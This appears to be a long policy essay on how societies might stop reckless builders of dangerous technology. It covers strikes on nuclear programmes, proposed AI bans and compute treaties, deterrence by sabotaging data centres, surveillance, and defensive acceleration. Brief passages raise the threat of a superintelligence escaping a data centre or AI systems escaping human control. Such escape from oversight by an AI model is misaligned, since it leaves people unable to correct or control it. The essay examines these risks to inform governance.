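| Israel bombs Iraq's Osirak reactor, 1981 | Iraq began a larger, secret programme |
| An American-led coalition bombs Iraq, 1991 | Inspectors dismantled the programme after the war |
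| The United States and its allies invade Iraq, 2003 | They found no active programme |
| Israel bombs a reactor in Syria, 2007 | Syria is not known to have rebuilt it |
| The Stuxnet computer worm damages Iranian centrifuges, about 2009–10 | Iran replaced roughly 1,000 machines and later installed many more |
| Israel and the United States bomb Iranian sites, June 2025 | Iran suspended cooperation with inspectors, who for months could not confirm the location of about 440 kilograms of highly enriched uranium |

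Bombing can destroy a nuclear facility, but it does not remove the knowledge or the wish to build another. It worked best in Syria, where the programme depended on one reactor and on North Korean help. In Iraq, the 1981 raid may have made the government more determined and taught it to hide its work. The 1991 war succeeded in stopping Iraq's programme because inspectors with unusual powers followed the bombing. In 2003, the United States and its allies invaded Iraq over a programme that no longer existed.

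Braithwaite came to doubt that violence belongs at the top of his pyramid. In *Limits on violence; limits on responsive regulatory theory*, he cites research by Erica Chenoweth and colleagues, who found that non-violent movements against governments succeeded twice as often as armed ones. He concluded that being able to escalate to violence does not always strengthen persuasion. The research is about citizens resisting their rulers, so it is weak evidence about air raids on reactors. But Iran's response in 2025 fits his concern, because the attack left the attackers knowing less about what Iran was doing.

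Force is also hardest to use against the most dangerous opponents. In 1994 the American government considered bombing North Korea's reactor but held back, partly because it feared a war that could have killed a great many people in South Korea. Such an attack has become far riskier since North Korea acquired nuclear weapons.

### A law that works everywhere

In 2008 Eliezer Yudkowsky considered relinquishing AI an impossible strategy because it seemed to need everyone's agreement. In April 2026 he argued for a ban backed by force. *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* says governments should halt the development of more capable AI before it leads to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. The ban would have to be effective everywhere, with the great powers making other countries comply.

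Yudkowsky's argument assumes that a single developer could cause the disaster alone. In his view, a superintelligence that escaped from a data centre in Iceland would be as deadly as one from California, so a national ban would protect nobody. Shutting down 5 per cent of AI research would only delay the same outcome slightly, rather than save 5 per cent of the victims.

He uses the same point to reject lawless violence. If someone attacked one company, its rivals would buy the chips it could no longer use. If a laboratory's head resigned, the owners would appoint another. He concludes that violence would fail even if there were no moral objection to it, and that the movement would lose public sympathy. He compares it to killing puppies to cure a child's cancer, which does not work however desperate the parent is. This replaceability argument is more convincing about attacks on individuals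 than about the value of delay, since a few months might matter if people used them to prepare a treaty.

Lawful force differs, in his account, because people can predict it and avoid it. He wants governments to announce in advance what they will do. If North Korea built an unmonitored data centre with stolen chips, the United States and China should tell it to shut the centre down, and destroy it with conventional weapons if it refused. He does not think North Korea would respond with nuclear weapons, but he would accept the risk. Anyone who thinks AI is much less likely to cause extinction than he does will find this policy far too dangerous. It also requires American and Chinese leaders to share his fear and to believe each other when they say they do.

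### How an agreement might be checked

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, has drafted such an agreement. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a coalition led by the United States and China. They think an American pause alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by both countries without worldwide enforcement might last a couple of years before someone else caught up.

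The agreement would sort training runs by the total number of computing operations they use.

| Operations used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| More than 10²⁴ | Forbidden |
| Between 10²² and 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring, using approved methods |
| Less than 10²² | Allowed freely |

The upper limit would prevent anyone from training another model equal to the Chinese DeepSeek-R1 in the same way, because training it took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations. People could keep using existing models, and the coalition would make exceptions for safe, specialised systems such as self-driving cars.

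To check compliance, governments would locate existing chips through sales records, electricity use, intelligence work and informants, and would track new ones from the factory. Nobody would be allowed to keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, outside a monitored site. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. If each performs 10¹⁵ operations per second and a training run uses 40 per cent of that speed, 16 chips would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and five years to reach the upper one. Even if governments found most of the chips, a cheat with a hundred hidden groups of 16 could reach the upper limit in 18 days, if he could link them efficiently.

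Better methods would weaken the limits even if nobody cheated. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of ability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 10²⁴ operations would need only 10²² after n years, where

3ⁿ = 100, so n ≈ 4.2

After little more than four years, anyone could train it without asking permission. The agreement would therefore also forbid research into better general methods. Scher and colleagues estimate that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can do such research, and propose that officials interview these researchers and protect informants. Banning research is a drastic step that endangers freedom, and the ban would be hard to enforce because ideas are much easier to hide than data centres.

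Scher and colleagues concede that the political will does not exist, that a member state might run a secret project, and that a new kind of AI might need few chips. They also warn that the halt must come before anyone trains a dangerous model, because governments would otherwise have to control how people use AI as well as how they train it. Open models have improved a great deal since the draft appeared, and nobody can recall the copies people have already downloaded.

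### Sabotage instead of trust

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang doubt that the great powers would honor a voluntary pause. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They point out that armed forces want abilities the pause would forbid, such as hacking. Without a reliable way to check compliance, each side would suspect the other of continuing in secret and would continue too.

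They propose to rely on fear instead. Under nuclear deterrence, neither side attacks because the other could destroy it in return. Under what Hendrycks and colleagues call Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, no state tries to dominate the world with AI because its rivals would sabotage the project first. They describe a ladder of responses:

1. spying on the developers
2. secret sabotage, such as spoiling a training run
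3. open cyberattacks on data centres or their power supply
4. physical attacks on data centres
5. wider hostilities

Data centres are easy to find and hard to protect, and burying one would take years, so states can deter a rival's dangerous AI project by threatening to sabotage it. Hendrycks and colleagues think this kind of deterrence already exists, though states should make it safer by agreeing on the steps of escalation, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals inspect them.

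The plan does not require rivals to trust each other, but each side must see what the other is doing and roughly agree on what counts as a bid for dominance. The step from an impressive AI system to a decisive one may be harder to recognise than a nuclear explosion. If the threshold is vague, a nervous government may attack an ordinary commercial project, or wait too long. Leading laboratories have continued to improve their models quickly since 2025, so if mutual fear already exists, it is not yet restraining them much. The threat of attack also does not deter a terrorist group with no data centre to lose, so Hendrycks and colleagues add chip controls.

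Their objection to treaties is also weaker than it first appears. They rely on inspections to keep sabotage from escalating, while Scher and colleagues rely on the threat of force to enforce a treaty. Both plans combine persuasion with force, as Braithwaite's pyramid does, and differ mostly in which comes first.

Recent history gives some support to sceptics of great-power agreement. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a replacement. Yudkowsky replies that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to limit the spread of nuclear weapons even as bitter enemies, because both expected to suffer in a nuclear war. However, they were asking other countries to give up weapons that they kept for themselves, whereas an AI halt would require the two leading powers to give up something they both want.

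On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called for countries to agree that people must always keep control of AI. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (UK Prime Minister's Office, 2026) says that Britain will use its 2027 presidency of the G20 group of large economies to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Governments are much more likely to sign this than MIRI's draft, because it asks for much less. The independent checks could grow into an inspection system. Without them, the compact would resemble the Biological Weapons Convention, which also began with a principle that nearly everyone accepted but has no inspection system.

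### What makes a builder stoppable

In these cases, governments have most reliably stopped developers who were unwilling to stop when those developers needed a scarce input, worked in a visible facility and depended on a few suppliers. The table compares the technologies discussed so far on these features, and its last column is a judgement.

| Technology | Scarce input | Visible facility | Few suppliers | Chance of stopping an unwilling builder |
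|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons | Yes | Usually | Yes | High for a small group, lower for a determined state |
| Training the most capable AI | Yes, for now | Yes | Yes | Good if the United States and China both want to, poor otherwise |
| Misusing a downloaded AI model | No | No | No | Low |
| Engineered viruses | Partly | No | No | Low to moderate |
| Editing one embryo | No | No | No | Low |
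| Cooling the planet | No, but it takes a large fleet of aircraft | Yes | Fairly few | High, unless a great power does it |

Secret projects that take longer are also easier to stop, because intelligence agencies have more time to notice them. If agencies had a 20 per cent chance each year of noticing a project, they would notice a ten-year project 89 per cent of the time but miss a three-month project 95 per cent of the time. A nuclear programme usually takes many years, but someone who already has the skill and materials to make a virus may give the agencies only one chance to notice.

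Detecting a project helps only if somebody is willing to act. North Korea's programme had a scarce input, a visible reactor and inspectors who caught the discrepancy, and it still produced a bomb. A private laboratory in a well-governed country cannot resist the police the way North Korea resisted other governments. Step 6 is therefore more plausible for companies and small groups that need something rare than for powerful states, or for individuals who need nothing rare.

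The features that make a technology controllable can disappear. Enriching uranium without large facilities is about as hard as it was decades ago, but DNA synthesis has become cheap and AI developers keep finding ways to do more with fewer chips. A government has a better chance of controlling AI through data centres now than it will once a dangerous model can be trained on equipment that fits in a garage.

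## The price of coercion and the case for defence

Step 6 of the argument is that society can stop the unwilling with an acceptable burden. Where there are chips or uranium to track, the burden is mostly money, paperwork and some loss of commercial secrecy. It is much heavier for a dangerous technology that people can build in a garage with no rare ingredient, because a government that wants to prevent it has to watch what people do in their garages instead of tracking materials.

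### Watching everyone

Bostrom argues that surveillance could become necessary because milder measures would fail. He imagines that somebody has found an easy way to cause mass destruction, the method has spread and anyone can get the ingredients. Censorship would come too late, and other people could rediscover the method. No government could quickly collect ingredients that are already everywhere, and threats of punishment do not deter someone who is willing to die. Governments would therefore need what he calls preventive policing, which means monitoring citizens closely enough to catch anyone who starts preparing an attack.

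His illustration is a "High-tech Panopticon". Everyone wears a "freedom tag", a deliberately Orwellian name for a device worn around the neck with cameras and microphones that record continuously. AI analyses the recordings as they arrive and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can question the wearer or send the police. He estimates that monitoring everyone would cost about $140 per person per year, less than 1 per cent of world output, and that savings on ordinary crime might cover this.

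Surveillance in most countries would not be enough if one malicious person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions. Bostrom writes that it would then be unacceptable for even one state to refuse surveillance. He compares a well-governed country that refuses because its constitution protects privacy to a failed state that shelters pirates. He also calls for much stronger global governance, to make such countries comply and to stop governments from using the dangerous technology themselves. A single superpower that could impose surveillance on everyone else in an emergency would be enough for his argument.

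The system would take years to build, but there might be only days or hours of warning. He therefore considers building it in advance and leaving it mostly switched off, which he admits amounts to "turnkey totalitarianism".

Bostrom argues that the case for surveillance is roughly as strong as the vulnerable world hypothesis is probable. He calls this a *pro tanto* reason, one that other considerations may outweigh, and gives no overall verdict. Critics sometimes take him to mean that even a slight chance of a catastrophic technology obliges governments to watch everyone. The misreading is understandable, because his paper's summary says that civilisation would need worldwide real-time surveillance to have a general capacity to deal with such inventions, and the word "general" is easy to miss. He thinks it may be prudent to begin with partial measures, such as tracking laboratory equipment,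 checking the backgrounds of staff and improving air filters, though these would cover only some of the possible dangers.

### Lasting tyranny

Bostrom concedes that surveillance on this scale could protect despots from rebellion and let an intolerant majority impose its views on everyone. People who knew that everything they said was recorded might become bland and conventional. He also concedes that a world government would be a single point of failure, because if a pernicious ideology captured it, there might be no other country left to show that people could live differently.

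In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Ćirković goes further and treats totalitarianism as part of the risk, rather than a side effect of reducing it. History gives him some support, since the Khmer Rouge killed roughly a fifth of Cambodia's people in under four years. That exceeds the 15 per cent threshold for devastation in the vulnerable world hypothesis, although the threshold refers to the world's population, not one country's. A world government whose mission required it to stay in power indefinitely would have a permanent excuse to crush dissent. It would also want powerful AI and perhaps nuclear weapons of its own.

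The Soviet Union's history is evidence against expecting surveillance to prevent the building of terrible weapons. The state watched its citizens closely while running the largest biological weapons programme in history, and its police helped keep the programme secret.

As a rough calculation, suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an easy means of mass destruction will devastate civilisation this century, and that worldwide surveillance would remove nine-tenths of that risk. If a lasting global tyranny would be about as bad as the devastation, the surveillance is worth having only if it raises the chance of such a tyranny by less than nine percentage points. If the original risk is 1 per cent, the limit is 0.9 points, and it is hard to believe that watching every human being would add so little. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Hanson (2018) doubts that the world is becoming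 vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too heavily on governance.

The best reply to people who fear that surveillance would enable tyranny is that someone may build the system anyway. Bostrom suggests that building it carefully in calm times might prevent a worse version from being built in a panic after the first city is destroyed. Its designers could require several independent bodies to agree before anyone saw a recording, and release only the details an investigation needed. These safeguards would probably restrain a prying official. They would do less against a government that had taken control of all the independent bodies, which is the case these people fear.

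### Who decides what is reckless

Somebody has to decide which builders to stop, and established companies have an interest in that decision. Sandberg, in *Differential Technology Development*, writes that Canada prohibited margarine in 1886 and did not finally allow it until 1949, largely because the dairy industry lobbied against it. American music and film companies backed bills against the phonograph and the video recorder. An AI company with a large legal department might likewise welcome safety rules that smaller rivals could not afford to follow.

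Officials with no such interest also make mistakes. In the 1960s Soviet censors allowed the physicist Pyotr Ufimtsev to publish his work on surfaces that do not reflect radar, because they saw no military value in it. American engineers translated it and used it for the stealth bomber. In the 1990s the American government made the opposite mistake when it restricted exports of encryption software and opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Encryption now protects online banking and shopping, so the officials had tried to hold back a technology that mostly defends people.

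A ban can fail even when officials judge the danger correctly. Bostrom advises scientists not to work on laser uranium enrichment because it might let a country make bomb material in a smaller, less visible plant. If governments banned it, companies seeking cheaper reactor fuel would obey, but North Korea would not. The ban might still be worthwhile, because North Korea would have fewer foreign designs to steal.

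Defenders of enforcement can answer that some judgements are easy. Bostrom limits his case to acts that a very large majority strongly opposes, such as destroying a city. Sandberg thinks people can foresee a danger most reliably when it follows from a technology's defining feature. Physicists knew long before they built a bomb that nuclear reactions release vastly more energy than chemical ones, and a project to make a virus spread more easily is plainly risky. A regulator who stopped only work of this kind would need little foresight. General-purpose AI is harder to judge, because the ability to find a flaw in a program can be used to repair the program or to attack it.

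Ćirković proposes to improve the judgement itself with a map of possible technologies that shows which depend on which, so that experts could identify the dangerous branches before anyone reached them. He compares the experts to a car mechanic who knows which parts tend to fail without knowing every part. But the mechanic has repaired that kind of car before, whereas nobody has experience of a technology that does not yet exist. A detailed map might also help someone looking for a dangerous branch.

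### People who would have harmed no one

Almost everyone in the Panopticon is innocent. Bostrom also discusses locking people up in advance, for example when unreliable indicators suggest a greater than 1 per cent chance that someone will try to destroy a city. He expects that after several cities had been destroyed, the public would accept imprisoning a hundred innocent people for each real plotter.

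Even that ratio would be difficult to achieve. Suppose that one person in a million is a plotter, or 8,000 worldwide, and that a screening system identifies 99 per cent of them while wrongly flagging one innocent person in a thousand. It would flag 7,920 plotters and eight million innocent people, or about a thousand innocent people for each plotter. It would have to wrongly flag only one innocent person in ten thousand to reduce that to about a hundred.

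The system would also miss 80 plotters. If any one of them could cause the whole harm, the world would have imprisoned millions of people and still be in danger. To have an even chance of catching all 8,000, the police would need a better than 99.99 per cent chance of catching each one. Policing, like persuasion, can therefore succeed with nearly everyone and still fail to prevent harm that a single builder could cause. The two do help each other a little, because if better teaching or fairer government halved the number of plotters, the police could be twice as likely to miss each one and still have the same chance of catching them all.

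In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill accepted that governments may prevent crimes as well as punish them, but he thought the power to prevent them was much easier to abuse than the power to punish them, because nearly any freedom makes some crime easier. If people used poisons only for murder, he thought, the state could rightly ban their sale. Since poisons also have innocent uses, he preferred to require sellers to record the buyer's name and address, the quantity and the stated purpose. A supplier of synthetic DNA who checks each order does much the same, with little inconvenience to honest scientists.

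In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan argue that a measure needs a stronger justification if it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who are not responsible for the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Screening DNA orders under an ordinary statute does fairly well by these criteria, while imprisoning someone by emergency decree on a 1 per cent suspicion fails all three.

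Quarantine is probably the best precedent for restricting innocent people. Most societies will confine someone who has done nothing wrong but may be carrying a deadly disease. However, quarantine is short and a test can end it, whereas no test can prove that someone would never have attacked a city. A milder alternative, which Bostrom mentions in a note, is to keep people under weak suspicion away from the necessary equipment and leave them otherwise free. A biologist wrongly excluded from a high-security laboratory loses a career opportunity. That is a real injury, but a court can review the exclusion and the government can pay compensation.

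### Whether repression makes more plotters

Ćirković also argues that surveillance could create some of the people it is supposed to catch. His example is Ye Wenjie, an astrophysics student in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death during China's Cultural Revolution. At a secret radio base, she later receives an alien message that urges humanity not to reply. By then she despises her own species, so she answers and invites an invasion. Ćirković suggests that totalitarianism radicalises a significant fraction of the people who would destroy civilisation. If so, more surveillance would produce more plotters, whose existence would justify still more surveillance.

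A novel can show how this might happen but not how often it does. Neither Kaczynski nor Asahara fits the pattern, because both grew up in democracies. Braithwaite's finding that punishment often makes people defiant supports a weaker version of the claim, although it comes mostly from research on ordinary regulation and crime.

Whether the backlash outweighs the benefit of surveillance depends on its size. If surveillance stopped half of all attempts, twice as many attempts would cancel the benefit, but if it stopped 99 per cent, attempts would have to increase a hundredfold. The backlash is therefore a strong objection to clumsy repression that catches few plotters, but a weaker one to a system that almost never fails. Ćirković himself concedes that the world might be unlucky enough to need something like the Panopticon, but he wants governments to try other things first, including programmes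 to draw people away from violent ideologies.

### Changing the order of inventions

Society might avoid much of this coercion by reducing the harm a reckless builder can do. A virus that would otherwise kill millions is far less dangerous if most people are already immune to it.

The case for working on defence often begins with Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually gain every important basic capability unless research effectively stops. Sandberg gives the example of Leonardo da Vinci's flying screw, which preceded the helicopter by about four centuries. The conjecture is about capabilities, such as flying straight up, that many different machines can provide. It would be false if it meant that every possible machine will be built, since there are more than anyone will have the time or matter to build.

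The conjecture is hard to refute by observation, because a technology that nobody has built may still be built later. It also doesn't specify when a technology will be built. Someone who accepts it should expect permanent bans to fail eventually, but can still try to influence which inventions come first.

Bostrom's idea of *differential technological development* is to delay dangerous technologies and speed up protective ones. Sandberg imagines people inventing vaccines before they began to cross oceans, which he thinks was quite possible. Vaccination might then have prevented the epidemics that killed so many people in the Americas.

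Sandberg sorts protective technologies by how they reduce danger. Some make the dangerous thing safer, such as the electronic locks that the United States began to put on its nuclear weapons in the 1960s. Others leave it unchanged and protect people from it, as a seat belt does. A third kind replaces it with something that provides the same benefit with less risk. For example, a vaccine that does not spread could replace the self-spreading animal vaccines that some researchers have proposed, and protect the same animals without the danger of an escape. None of these technologies work unless people use them properly. Military officers resented the locks on nuclear weapons and may have set the codes to all zeros.

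Protective work has an important advantage over restraint. It is a best-shot good in Hirshleifer's sense, so one willing funder may be enough. Variety of opinion makes a reckless project likely to find a backer, but it also helps a neglected safety project find one.

Funders can also make a defence cheap by buying a lot of it. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20 per cent each time the total number shipped has doubled. At that rate, ten doublings cut the price to about 11 per cent of its starting level. Air filters might not follow the same curve, but governments could subsidise them as they did solar power, which took decades of support before it could compete.

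### Defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, has turned this idea into a political programme, which he calls "decentralized and democratic differential defensive acceleration" in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025). He wants people to build technologies that favour defenders and don't require giving more power to a central authority. He thinks the two aims belong together because, where attack is easy, people either live in constant danger or accept a protector who may never give up power.

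Buterin objects to central control partly because the authorities can cause the danger themselves. He expects that if superintelligent AI causes a catastrophe, the military will be the most likely culprit, and points out that governments usually exempt their own armed forces from safety rules. He also criticises the World Health Organization for taking years to acknowledge that Covid spreads through the air. He does not think slowing technology can work for ever, since whoever cheats most discreetly will get ahead.

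The objection Buterin found most compelling came from people who work on AI safety. They said that defence might be a fine plan with fifty years to prepare, but that powerful AI could be three years away. He responded by adding some compulsion to his plan. He would begin with legal liability, including for the owners of equipment that an AI hacks and uses to do harm, so that they have a reason to secure it. If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies signed a new permission every week, and the signatures would work for all the chips or for none. This power would be drastic, but less open to favouritism than a licence, because nobody could use it to switch off only a rival's chips.

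### Vaccines and clean air

Buterin imagines a pandemic in 2042 to illustrate what defence might look like. In his story, air filters are already in wide use, and pocket devices warn people when the virus is present. About 60 per cent of people respond by wearing masks and staying at home if they test positive, and the outbreak ends. He gives no trial results for open-source vaccines or air filters, but the arithmetic behind the story is sound.

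An epidemic shrinks when each patient infects fewer than one other person on average. Suppose that a patient would otherwise infect R people, and that a fraction c of the population takes precautions that work perfectly. The epidemic then shrinks if

R × (1 − c) < 1

When c is 0.6, this holds for any R below 2.5. If filters and ventilation had already prevented 40 per cent of infections, the same behaviour could stop a virus with an original R of about 4.

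Ethical teaching cannot stop every reckless virologist, and a single refusal can be enough to cause disaster. But public appeals can stop an epidemic without reaching everybody, because defence may need only 60 per cent of people to cooperate. The required share rises with the contagiousness of the disease. For a virus as infectious as measles, with an R of about 15, 93 per cent of people would need to take perfect precautions without filters.

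Vaccines have the strongest record. *Global impact of the first year of COVID-19 vaccination* (Watson et al., 2022) used a mathematical model to estimate that they prevented 19.8 million deaths in that first year. But Britain's first approval came almost 11 months after the genome was published, and countries recorded about 1.8 million Covid deaths in 2020. An attacker might also release several viruses at once. Clean air works before anybody knows which virus is coming, although how much it cuts infections in ordinary buildings is less certain.

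Defence can involve coercion too. Buterin thinks vaccine mandates and compulsory distancing caused a political backlash that may last for decades. Ceiling air filters require much less of the people they protect.

### Repairing software with AI

Computer defenders have dealt with a similar change before. Automated programs have for years been better than unaided people at finding software flaws, and anyone can download them. Kapoor and Narayanan report in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that these programs became core tools for defenders, who know their own systems better than attackers do and have fuller access to them. They admit that in the early years of internet security, 15-year-olds could bring down major shopping websites.

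In 2026 AI companies are trying to give defenders a head start again. Anthropic's Project Glasswing lets selected organisations use a powerful model to look for flaws in important software, and OpenAI offers grants for cybersecurity. A model can search the code, check that a flaw is real and draft a repair, and the software's maintainers then review and release it. AI does less to speed up the last step, when a hospital or school installs the repair. Until then, attackers can study the repair to find the flaw, as an open model did in Epoch AI's test on Firefox. Kapoor and Narayanan consider the companies' programmes important but insufficient, because schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies still lack the capacity to defend themselves.

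*How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) argues on theoretical grounds that when both sides invest more, attackers often gain first and defenders later. In a simple model, a program has 100 flaws, attackers and defenders each independently find any given flaw with probability p, and defenders repair all those they find. As investment raises p, the average number of flaws that only the attackers know about, 100 × p × (1 − p), rises until p reaches 0.5 and then falls.

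| Chance that each side finds a given flaw | Flaws that only attackers know about | Flaws they can use against someone who never installs repairs |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 10 |
| 50% | 25 | 50 |
| 90% | 9 | 90 |
| 99% | 1 | 99 |

Better tools eventually protect careful users almost completely, but users who never install fixes become steadily easier to attack. In practice, defenders may also search for flaws earlier or harder than attackers do, which is the purpose of giving them early access to the tools.

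### Preparing before a capability spreads

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI policy researcher Helen Toner makes the most developed case for using such delays deliberately. She accepts that AI could help terrorists carry out catastrophic attacks, but rejects the plan to keep dangerous models from them indefinitely, because matching the abilities of earlier leading models costs less each year, even though training the best model costs more. She compares this to a world in which bomb-makers needed less and less uranium, until the traces in the soil of a large garden were enough. Inspectors would have to watch ever more people and would still miss a growing number of bombs.

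Toner calls the time between a capability's first appearance and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During it, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. She suggests helping operators of power grids and other vital services improve their security, building the newest AI into defensive software, screening DNA orders, stockpiling protective equipment and developing vaccines that work against whole families of viruses. She supports short delays in releasing dangerous models because they lengthen the buffer. Better forecasts also lengthen it by letting preparations start earlier.

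*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) likewise argues that controlling which AI systems people build and how those systems spread becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows, and blocks good uses along with bad ones. It proposes adaptation to complement those controls.

The buffer is now short, because open models are only four to seven months behind the best closed ones in cyber capability. Producing a Covid vaccine in an emergency took longer than that. Work on most of the items on Toner's list therefore has to begin before the capability exists. She thought the warning about biology had already come, because OpenAI had reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats. But in the trial held in the summer of 2025, novices with AI did no better at the core laboratory work than those without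 it. The warning may have been early, which would give governments more time to prepare if they use it.

Kapoor and Narayanan observe that preparation needs legislatures, agencies and local institutions to cooperate for years, while a president can restrict a company with one order. This helps to explain why governments choose restrictions even where preparation would do more good. Toner adds that her plan might fail if AI advances very quickly, and that she is much less confident that adaptation would protect against AI systems that escape human control.

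### When attack is cheaper

The main objection to relying on defence is Persson and Savulescu's point that destruction is often easier. An attacker can choose one undefended place, while defenders have to protect everywhere. Bostrom accepts differential development as a way to gain time but says it cannot solve the problem if destruction keeps its advantage even after both sides have the best possible technology.

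The table shows how much depends on whether a defence is coming. It is based on an assumed 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic attack each year once a capability spreads.

| Situation | Delay before the capability spreads | Chance of an attack |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ready in 5 years | None | 41% before the defence is ready |
| Defence ready in 5 years | 2 years | 27% before the defence is ready |
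| No defence | None | 96% within 30 years |
| No defence | 2 years | 95% within 30 years |

Delaying the capability by two years removes about a third of the risk in the first case and hardly any in the second. People who argue for a pause or a ban should therefore be able to say what defence could be developed in that time. If no defence is expected, the ban has to last, and enforcing it gets harder as the technology gets cheaper.

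The evidence on attack and defence differs between technologies. In software, defenders have a good chance if they install repairs, because one repair can protect every copy of a program. Encryption is a favourable case. Sandberg describes how the NSA, Google and others are preparing codes that a quantum computer could not break, before anyone has one powerful enough to break the present codes. When Anthropic and OpenAI announced the weaknesses they had found in December 2026, replacements were already available.

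Pathogens are harder to defend against, since a virus can spread around the world much faster than anyone has ever made and distributed a new vaccine. Nuclear weapons are harder still. After eighty years, nobody has a reliable defence against a large missile attack, and people have relied instead on deterrence and control of the materials. Mirror bacteria might be the hardest of all.

Nuclear weapons and mirror bacteria are also among the easiest of these technologies to control, because building them takes rare materials or years of funding. The argument for the Panopticon applies to a technology that people can neither defend against nor control through its ingredients. An engineered virus may come closest, but vaccines, filters and DNA screening each provide some protection against it. A government that neglects these protections has not yet shown that it needs the power to watch everyone.
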